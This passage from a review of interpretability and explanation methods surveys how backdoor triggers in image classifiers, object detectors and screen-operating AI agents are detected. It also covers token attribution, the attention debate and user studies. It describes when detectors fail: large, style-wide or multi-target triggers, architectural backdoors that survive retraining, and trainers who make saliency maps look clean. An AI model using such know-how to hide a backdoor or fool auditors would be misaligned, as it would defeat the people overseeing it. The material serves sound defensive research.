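| Patch placed on the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object naturally in the scene | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31–43% |

A fork anywhere in a photograph could make the network answer "cicada". Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any image. Each of the others worked only on images of one class; a green star, for example, worked only on pictures of wallets. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

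The saliency test was generous to the methods because it assumed that the engineer already had images containing the trigger, and it used only the patches, which have a definite location. Casper and colleagues applied 16 methods to 100 such images, using the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patch backdoors. They measured the correlation between each map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient and LIME, did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

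Like Lin and colleagues' overlap measure, the correlation penalises a map that marks only the part of the patch the network uses. The patches were 64 pixels wide in 224-by-224 images, so if the network used only a quarter of a patch and a map marked exactly that quarter, the correlation would be 0.48. The patch size may also have suited occlusion, which Casper and colleagues warn is known to work poorly on small features, very large features and sets of features.

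### Asking people to name the trigger

The second part of the study used methods that don't need an image containing the trigger. Seven came from earlier work, and the researchers developed the last two in the table. For each backdoor, they made 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten that best met the method's objective.

| Method | What it produces | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A reconstructed mask and pattern | Among the worst |
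| Fourier feature visualisation, inner neurons | Pictures of ten neurons that raise the target class's logit | Among the worst |
| Fourier feature visualisation, class logit | Pictures of the target class | Among the worst |
| The same for inner neurons, drawn by a small network | Smoother pictures of inner neurons | In between |
| The same for the class logit, drawn by a small network | Smoother pictures of the target class | Among the best |
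| Adversarial patch | A patch that causes the wrong label on many images | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversary | A patch from an image generator, made by altering its internal activations | Among the best |
| Robust feature-level adversary, retrained generator | Many such patches from one generator | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Real photographs that act like the generated patches | Among the best |

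The researchers then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine methods. For every backdoor, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

No single method reached 50 per cent on average, and none revealed the style triggers. The group that saw pictures from all nine methods did best, but its lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues attribute the possible advantage to the methods' different priors, which make each method favour different kinds of pictures. Pictures of inner neurons helped less than those of the class logit, probably because several neurons together detect a trigger and many of the chosen neurons also respond to unrelated things. CLIP did worse than the human participants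 on the same test.

A correct choice doesn't always mean the picture showed the trigger. The options for a style trigger were images, and noise may happen to look more like one image than the others. The researchers suspect this helped TABOR, whose pictures of the style triggers were essentially noise. An open question such as "What does this show?" would probably have produced lower scores.

Unlike the other methods, SNAFUE returns real photographs. It makes synthetic patches that cause the wrong label, then searches about 265,000 natural images for those that produce similar activations in the network, and tests the closest matches. Its results are easier to describe than synthetic pictures, but it can find only what the collection contains. When the researchers added the four real patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE placed only two of them in its top ten. It also found weaknesses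 that nobody had planted, such as that pasting a cat onto a photocopier could make a network label the image "printer".

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods achieve more than saliency methods while needing less. Synthesis methods do need less in that they work without an image containing the trigger. A person who already has such an image, such as a photograph with a smiley emoji stuck on it, may notice the trigger without a saliency map. But the experiments do not compare the two kinds of method directly, because the saliency methods had to match the outline of a patch, while the synthesis methods had to help people choose the trigger from a list.

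The researchers also caution that they tested only twelve backdoors and one style of question, and that the results may depend on the survey's design. As in other tests with planted triggers, success may not carry over to ordinary bugs, which may be harder to find. The researchers are also unsure how strongly failure on this test counts against a tool.

### When the assumptions fail

Trigger reconstruction works best when the trigger is small, stays in one part of the image, looks the same every time and leads to a single class, but a backdoor can violate any of these conditions.

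A larger trigger weakens the signal. If the last mask in the earlier example had a size of 85 instead of 20, its index would be 1.35 and the test would not flag the model. Doan and colleagues cite a reported trigger size limit for Neural Cleanse of 6.25 per cent of the image. No method enabled the survey participants to identify triggers that change the style of the whole image.

The test can also miss backdoors when there are several target classes. Suppose three of five classes have backdoors and the masks have sizes 20, 22, 24, 95 and 100. The median is now 24 and the scaled deviation is 5.9, so the smallest mask has an index of 0.7, which is too low to flag it. The two clean classes are the outliers, but the test does not flag them because their masks are large.

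Triggers can also vary from one image to the next. Abbasi and colleagues find that many reconstruction tools work on reusable patches but perform poorly on triggers that depend on the input. Popovic and colleagues found, however, that networks trained with such triggers often also responded to a fixed trigger that worked on any image, apparently as a by-product of the training, and that a search could find this fixed trigger.

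Their own method, DeBackdoor, does not compare classes with each other. It searches for any trigger with a high attack success rate, using only the model's outputs. The ordinary success rate is hard to optimise because it changes only when a prediction changes. DeBackdoor replaces it with the average over images of

1 / (1 + exp(−λδ))

where δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, and λ controls how steep the curve is. If a change to the trigger moves δ from −0.4 to −0.2, the prediction stays the same, but with λ = 10 this score rises from 0.02 to 0.12. The search can therefore tell that it is moving in the right direction. It also sometimes accepts a worse trigger early on, so that it doesn't get stuck.

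On the competition's models, DeBackdoor outperformed all 39 submissions. It separated clean from backdoored models perfectly except for digit classifiers with patch triggers, where the area under the ROC curve was about 0.9. This area is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one. The method relaxes earlier assumptions about trigger size and the number of targets, but the user must still specify which kinds of trigger to look for, such as patches, blended patterns or warping.

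Backdoors built into a network's architecture are harder still to deal with. Childress and colleagues report that trigger reconstruction rarely addresses them. In one study they cite, other researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean photographs. The architectural backdoor kept a success rate of 96.2 per cent, while the rate for an ordinary backdoor fell below 2 per cent.

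### Alarms without sabotage

A search can also find a working trigger in a model that nobody has attacked. In the competition's digit classifiers, triggers measured up to 10 by 10 pixels in images of 28 by 28. A patch of that size can turn another digit into something like an 8, so DeBackdoor found effective triggers for the class "8" in clean networks. Popovic and colleagues call this a natural backdoor.

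Wang, Yao and colleagues are not very concerned about such false alarms, because the flagged classes really are easier to reach and the model's owner may want to know this. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use the model, but someone accusing a supplier of sabotage would need other evidence, such as poisoned training data or a comparison with clean models of the same kind.

### Object detectors

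An object detector returns a list of boxes and labels, so a backdoor can make objects vanish, add objects that aren't there or relabel everything in the scene. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested backdoor detection methods on attacks that affect the whole scene. ODSCAN, which reconstructs triggers for object detectors, labelled every model clean. Half the models in each test were clean, so its accuracy was always 50 per cent.

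ODSCAN looks for a local patch of one colour that changes one particular class into another. These attacks had no such pair of classes, and some used patterned triggers. Raising the number of optimisation steps from 30 to 100 didn't help.

The researchers' alternative, DistScan, runs the detector on clean images and counts how often each class appears among the raw predictions, before the detector removes duplicates. It then compares these proportions with those in the training data, without trying to find the trigger. If 30 per cent of the objects in the training data were people but only 10 per cent of the raw predictions are, the training may have included something else. DistScan classified 96.99 per cent of models correctly on average, but this is a best case because the researchers chose each method's threshold to give the best accuracy on the same models. On further attacks and detectors,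 DistScan's mean area under the ROC curve was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN.

DistScan gives one number for the whole model and no location. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a method that examines each image while the detector is in use. The method blends in different backgrounds and records how the detector's confidence in each object varies. Confidence in a real car may drop in an unusual setting, but confidence in a false "person" produced by a trigger stays nearly the same everywhere. Confidence in stop signs is also stable because they all look alike, so the method compares suspiciously stable objects with reference pictures of their class. A second test adds new objects to the image and is meant to catch triggers that make things disappear.

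### Agents that operate a screen

Some AI agents take a screenshot and an instruction and return an action, such as a click at a given position. A backdoored agent may ignore the instruction when a particular icon appears on the screen. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) detects this by checking what controls each action. It changes the instruction to name another button, separately blurs each region of the screenshot, and measures how far each change moves the agent's internal state. Normally the instruction has a large effect. When a trigger is active, the instruction may have unusually little effect, or one region may have an unusually large effect.

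Kou and colleagues choose four regions to blur. The candidates come from the text and buttons on the screen, a fixed grid, and a saliency map made by multiplying gradients by the input. The decision depends on the effect of the blurring, not on the map. They avoid relying on the agent's own attention because the agent may be compromised.

They tested five kinds of trigger on an agent based on a 3-billion-parameter model, with the false alarm rate set to 1 per cent. The last two columns show how well the returned region located the trigger in correctly flagged cases.

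| Trigger | Detected | Centre of the region inside the trigger | Overlap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon in a corner, causes a fixed click | 100% | 86% | 67% |
| Banner, causes a click on it | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Icon in a random place, causes a click on it | 96% | 91% | 14% |
| Icon in a corner, causes typing | 99.9% | 49% | 32% |
| Pattern blended over the whole screen | 90% | Always, trivially | 1% |

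The region usually shows where a local trigger is but rarely shows its extent. For the banner, the region's centre was almost always in the right place, but no region overlapped the banner by more than half. Kou and colleagues describe the region as a pointer for a human operator, who takes over when the alarm sounds.

Much of the detection rate comes from measuring how unusual the agent's internal state is. That measurement alone detected at least 89 per cent of the triggers in four of the five groups, but only 53 per cent of the icons in random places, where the extra tests helped most. On two more models that the researchers had set aside, IDEA detected 97.5 and 88.3 per cent. On each model a different simple method did better than IDEA, but neither of those methods did well on both.

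An alarm may be caused by a hostile screen rather than a backdoor, because a clean agent may also obey a misleading banner. The researchers therefore used clean agents as a control.

The newer detectors rely more on measuring how outputs or internal states respond to controlled changes and less on recovering a picture of the trigger, so they can detect triggers that are hard to show in a picture. However, an investigator may learn little from an alarm about what the trigger looks like, and would need to know this to find other affected inputs.

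### Audits by a third party

Someone who controls a model's training can make its saliency maps and feature visualisations look normal while the model still misbehaves. Clean-looking maps are therefore not evidence that a supplier's model is safe, even if an outside auditor recomputes them from the model. Auditors should choose their own test images and measure how the model's outputs change. Methods that read internal states, including IDEA, still depend partly on information that whoever trained the model could have influenced.

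A positive finding is much easier to verify than a negative one. If an auditor finds a small patch that sends nearly every image to one class, anyone with access to the model can check the finding by pasting the patch onto new images. If the search finds nothing, the report should list the trigger types, sizes and target classes it covered, because the result is little evidence about any others. Even full access to the weights doesn't guarantee an answer. Childress and colleagues cite a proof that some altered weights are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones.

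An audit should therefore also examine where the model came from. Records of the training data and code can reveal tampering that tests of the finished model miss, but reviewers can miss it too. In a study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37 per cent of professional reviewers noticed a malicious addition to a network's architecture. A compromised compiler can also add a backdoor after training, so auditors need to test the compiled version that will run.

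## Explaining language models with the same tools

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and either predicts the next token or assigns the text to a class. Researchers can score tokens much as they score pixels, and can collect the texts that most activate a unit, as they do with images. But a token can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, which complicates methods that use gradients or remove parts of the input.

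### Scoring words

The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The gradient has one entry for each of these numbers, so a token gets a list of scores instead of one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes two ways to reduce this list to one number. The first takes the length of the gradient. The second, gradient times input, multiplies each entry by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results. If a token has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (2, −1), the length is about 2.2, but gradient times input gives 2 − 2 = 0. As with pixels, the length measures sensitivity, while gradient times input estimates the token's contribution.

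Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, often a vector of zeros or the embedding of a placeholder for a hidden word. Most points on the path from the baseline to the real embedding match no word, so the method averages gradients at inputs the model never receives in normal use.

Deleting a word to test its importance can leave a sentence unlike most training text. "The film was not good" is still an ordinary sentence without "not", but without "film" it becomes "the was not good". *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) therefore replaces the word with alternatives sampled from a language model. Suppose a classifier gives "the film was great" a 0.9 probability of being positive. The language model replaces "great" with "good" half the time, "long" 30 per cent of the time and "bad" 20 per cent of the time, and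 the classifier gives these versions 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.57, so "great" gets a score of 0.33, the drop from 0.9. The score will be misleadingly low if the rest of the sentence makes a positive word almost certain, just as it is when an image generator draws a dog's missing ear back in.

Token scores can reveal real faults, as LIME did for the classifier that relied on the word "Posting". Deleting the suspicious word is an easy way to confirm such a fault. Token scores are much worse at showing how words combine. For example, separate scores for "not" and "good" do not show that "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

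### Relevance through attention layers

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines an attention weight, and the layer's output is a weighted average of the values. Layer-wise relevance propagation was designed for sums with fixed weights, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so the method needs a new rule.

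*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of dividing relevance between attention weights and values. The older method treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values, so a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word gets no relevance for doing so. The newer method, AttnLRP, gives half to the weights and half to the values, then passes the weights' half back to the queries and keys.

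AttnLRP's product rule splits relevance equally between two factors, so its scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, x₃ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets 12 instead. The rule is therefore not implementation invariant. Gradient times input gives every factor 24 in both cases, but those scores add up to 72, whereas the equal split's scores add up to the output.

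You and colleagues also compared the two solutions on BERT, a language model from 2018, using leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing one token at a time. Results from treating the attention weights as constants agreed better with these scores, especially in the middle and later layers, although AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. This doesn't settle which is more faithful, because leave-one-out gives a score of zero to each of two redundant words, just as occlusion does to two redundant pixels.

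Grammar provides a test with a more definite answer. A verb has to agree with its subject, so a model that prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" should be using "keys". Arras and colleagues explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms in about 29,000 examples of real text. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens was part of the subject. ALTI-Logit is another method that divides the logit among the tokens.

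| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Plain gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The better methods find the subject far more often than chance, which is good evidence that token attribution can locate a known cause. But the best method differs between model families, and Arras and colleagues do not know why. The test also assumes that the model relies on the subject, but in "the keys to the cabinets" a model could get the verb right by using the second noun, which is also plural.

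### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights already provide one number per token, and many papers have presented them as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on networks with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information along. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the words with high weights are responsible for the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

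Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights rank words in the same order as gradients do, and whether changing the weights changes the prediction. Neither was consistently true. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged about 0.44 for film reviews and only 0.07 to 0.21 for newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the attention fell mainly on "waste", but they found other weights that favoured words such as "was" and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed that probability by only 0.006.

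This is partly because a recurrent network passes information along the text, so each position already contains information from its neighbours by the time the attention layer acts. If the network has spread a negative signal so that every position holds the value −4, any weighted average is also −4. In simpler models that process each word separately, agreement with gradients was much higher, at about 0.67 for film reviews and over 0.7 for newsgroup posts.

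Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text and disconnected them from the part of the network that computes them, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They proposed four tests, and measured performance with the F₁ score:

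- They retrained the networks with equal attention on every word. On two news datasets the score fell by less than 0.01, so attention was barely needed there and those datasets could not settle the question. For diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained eight networks with different seeds. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between seeds that finding alternatives was unremarkable.
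- They gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while using different attention. This worked, with little loss of accuracy, but when they gave such weights to the simpler network, its score on the diabetes task was only 0.503.

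The third test shows that attention weights are not arbitrary. Like ROAR, though, it measures which words carry information about the label, and the original network may not have relied on those words. The fourth test supports Jain and Wallace more than the paper's title suggests, because it produced trained networks with similar predictions but very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

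Later work narrowed the disagreement but did not settle it. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reports that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on the task. Altering the weights has little effect when a model classifies a single text, but it badly damages performance on translation and on tasks that compare two texts. In one study the paper reviews, removing the words with the most attention changed the decision less often than removing the words with the largest gradients. The paper also notes that researchers often judge attention against gradients or LIME, which can themselves mislead. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

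Bastings and Filippova take a more practical view. They see no reason for developers to use attention weights to find out which words mattered to a prediction, because the weights describe only one step of the computation, while saliency methods follow it from input to output. Their argument is persuasive, but choosing between saliency methods remains difficult. People still use attention this way. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation, but also removes the highest-ranked sentences to see whether the prediction changes, which is better evidence than the weights.

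### What a neuron's top sentences show

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several collections of text for the sentences that activated neurons in BERT's last layer most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described events, and those from novels described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had used only one collection would have had a clear but misleading description of the neuron.

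To see how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and in 14 per cent of the random sets. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Both people also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role.

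BERT tends to give similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction will often resemble each other. Different collections of sentences also occupy different regions of activation space. Suppose a neuron's activation is the first of two coordinates. Its top sentences might be questions about songs at (5, 1) and (5, 1.1) in one collection and dated events at (5, −4) and (5, −4.1) in another, all with the same activation of 5.

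Some meanings did carry over between collections. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4 per cent did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the illusion by using text from many sources to study neurons that promote one specific next token. It acknowledges that a neuron that peaks in only one kind of text could still mislead.

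### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for clearer units in language models. An encoder turns a layer's activations a into a much longer list of features z, and a decoder reconstructs the activations from them:

z = TopK(Wa + b), a ≈ Vz + c

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the reconstruction accurate. A layer of 512 activations gets 32,768 features if there are 64 times as many features as activations, and with k = 32, at most 32 of them are active on any one token. That is too many features to describe by hand, so a language model reads the text that most activates each feature and writes a description. A scoring program then marks tokens in other examples, and a language model uses the description to judge which marks are correct.

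*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the randomisation idea to this procedure. It compared Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters against copies that had random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models.

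A further control suggests why. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the scores fell almost to chance. In an ordinary random network, "river" has the same embedding every time and the random layers process it consistently, so a feature can respond reliably to "river", and a description that mentions the word will score highly. The description is correct, but it isn't evidence of anything the network learned in training.

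Features from trained and random networks did differ in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread using entropy, which is 0 bits for a single token and 2 bits for four tokens with equal shares. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features become more abstract, while features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The results therefore do not show that features from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They recommend comparing every result with random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

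### Dead salmons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Its examples include saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and models' written reasoning, which often does not match their computation.

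The paper's demonstration uses a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. It correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive, and many correlations are nominally significant. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a thousand unrelated directions would give about 50 such results by chance, and correcting for the number of tests would probably remove them. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicts sentiment better than chance. The network is untrained, but its activations still carry information about the words in the review.

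The paper distinguishes four types of failure. The table pairs each with an example.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result comes from chance, a small sample or uncorrected tests | Correlations with sentiment in a random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | Separate word scores for "not good" |
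| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Different attention weights, same prediction |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement concerns something else | A probe finds sentiment, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it |

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem. Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces every output, but switching off A would show the same for B. The two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which an explanation based on B alone fails to predict. Setting B to 1 instead rules out an explanation based on A alone, so only an explanation that includes both parts fits the results.

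For false discoveries, the proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network, where B is now a number, and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Twenty random copies are enough for a p-value of 0.048 if none of them does as well as the trained network. In a test with 100 random copies of BERT, sentiment probes beat guessing in every layer of the trained model, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the copies grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

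In a third experiment, which had a more positive result, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations for their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation, and randomised layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the randomised ones, so training had added geographical information that the test could detect.

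The paper responds to five alternative views. Some researchers expect better methods to solve the problem, but many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. Others believe that a network implements one true algorithm, but researchers would still need evidence that singles it out. A third group would choose the simplest explanation, but simplicity does not decide between A and B. A fourth would treat explanations as descriptive statistics, which cannot support causal claims about components. Pragmatists would judge an explanation by its usefulness. The paper largely supports this view, but adds that a test of usefulness also needs a comparison with chance.

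The paper makes an exception for exploratory work, such as reading the sentences that most activate a neuron to get ideas. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar exception in their advice on feature visualisation.

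## Testing whether explanations help people

A saliency map can pass the tests in the earlier sections and still not help the person who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers give people a task, show only some of them the explanation and compare the results. Casper and colleagues' survey on triggers and the experiments on predicting a unit's activation were tests of this kind. For explanations of single predictions, the task is usually to predict the model's output, spot its errors, choose the better of two models or make a decision with the model's help.

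### Designing the test

The task used to test an explanation should match the explanation's intended use. A developer needs to know how the model will behave on new inputs, while a doctor needs to diagnose more patients correctly. A doctor who could predict a model's output perfectly might still follow it when it was wrong.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

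When people are tested on predicting a model's output, an explanation of the test input can reveal the answer. LIME's explanations, for example, include a predicted probability, so people can read the output directly from them. Hase and Bansal therefore gave no explanations for the inputs people were tested on.

People can also score well by ignoring the model. If a model labels 90 per cent of animal photographs correctly, a person who recognises the animals can predict 90 per cent of its outputs by giving the correct label each time. If the researchers choose test images so that the model is wrong on half of them, this strategy scores only 50 per cent.

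The control group should see the same examples and predictions without the explanations. Otherwise, an improvement may come from the examples. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues added a second control group, which saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each image. These maps don't depend on the model, so they help test whether any coloured overlay would help, perhaps by making people look more carefully.

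A stricter control uses deliberately wrong explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If clinicians respond the same way to real and shuffled explanations, they are not using the content of the explanations.

### Why ratings are a poor measure

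Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 answers from 32 students about models that classified film reviews and predicted people's incomes. They tested LIME, three other kinds of explanation and a combination of all four. LIME raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (with a margin of error of 9 points), from a baseline of about 71 per cent. No method clearly helped with the film reviews. Explanations that compared an input with a typical example raised students' accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points.

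These were the only two significant results in 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance. The same students took each test before and after seeing the explanations, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Colin and colleagues avoided this by assigning different people to each condition.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 changed accuracy by between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

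In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch for images. They divided 166 graduates in computing and related subjects into three groups and showed each group maps from either Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps. They then estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

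| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps, 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical measures on which it did best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The differences in satisfaction and trust were not significant. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than the other two methods, although guided backpropagation did best on the mathematical measures, including the deletion score. Even the measures that were related to people's accuracy were often related in the wrong direction. For example, people made worse estimates when LIME maps were more stable under small changes to the image.

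The study had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of them helped. An error rate of 37 per cent may even be worse than people would get by always answering "correct". If the classifier labelled three quarters of the photographs correctly, they would be wrong only 25 per cent of the time.

### When location is enough

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and tested six methods on three tasks. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In the second, a classifier separated two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, a standard ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without any maps. The table gives the average accuracy over the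 three rounds.

| What people saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map that ignores the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

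Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people notice the reliance on the background. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients significantly helped with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is weak, because accuracy on the leaves was slightly higher with maps that ignored the model than with no maps.

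Deletion scores did not predict which methods would help. Colin and colleagues suggest a better explanation, based on their finding that maps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. This supports Rudin's complaint that maps show only where the relevant pixels are. A map that marks snow is enough if the classifier uses snow, but if the classifier distinguishes two foxes by the shape of their ears, a map that marks the ears in both doesn't show what about them matters. However, with only three tasks, other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

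### Spotting the model's errors

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a classifier's label for a photograph. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One of the heatmaps came from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier.

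| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation, a learned mask | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photographs, people did significantly better with the similar images than with Grad-CAM. They could see, for instance, that the birds in the predicted class had different colours from the bird in the photograph. For dogs, the similar images and extremal perturbation both made people significantly worse at the task. In a small follow-up with machine learning researchers, six who saw similar images scored 76.7 per cent and five who saw Grad-CAM scored 68 per cent.

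The mix of photographs was unusually hard. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, and half of those errors occurred because the researchers had imperceptibly altered the image to fool the classifier. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, better than any group did on dogs.

The researchers also estimated accuracy for a normal mix of unaltered photographs. Accepting every label above a confidence cut-off would be right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and people with heatmaps did 6 to 8 points better than the cut-off. This is good evidence that heatmaps can help, but the heatmap that did not depend on the classifier produced a gain in the same range. Some of the benefit may therefore come from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from showing them anything about the model.

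Nguyen and colleagues cite studies outside image classification in which highlighting important features helped people judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect fake reviews and predict dangerously low oxygen levels from patients' records. When people estimated house prices, highlighting helped only marginally and sometimes made them less accurate.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

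Medical researchers often judge a map by whether it marks the place a radiologist would mark. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others outlined it again so the researchers could compare the maps with how closely experts normally agree.

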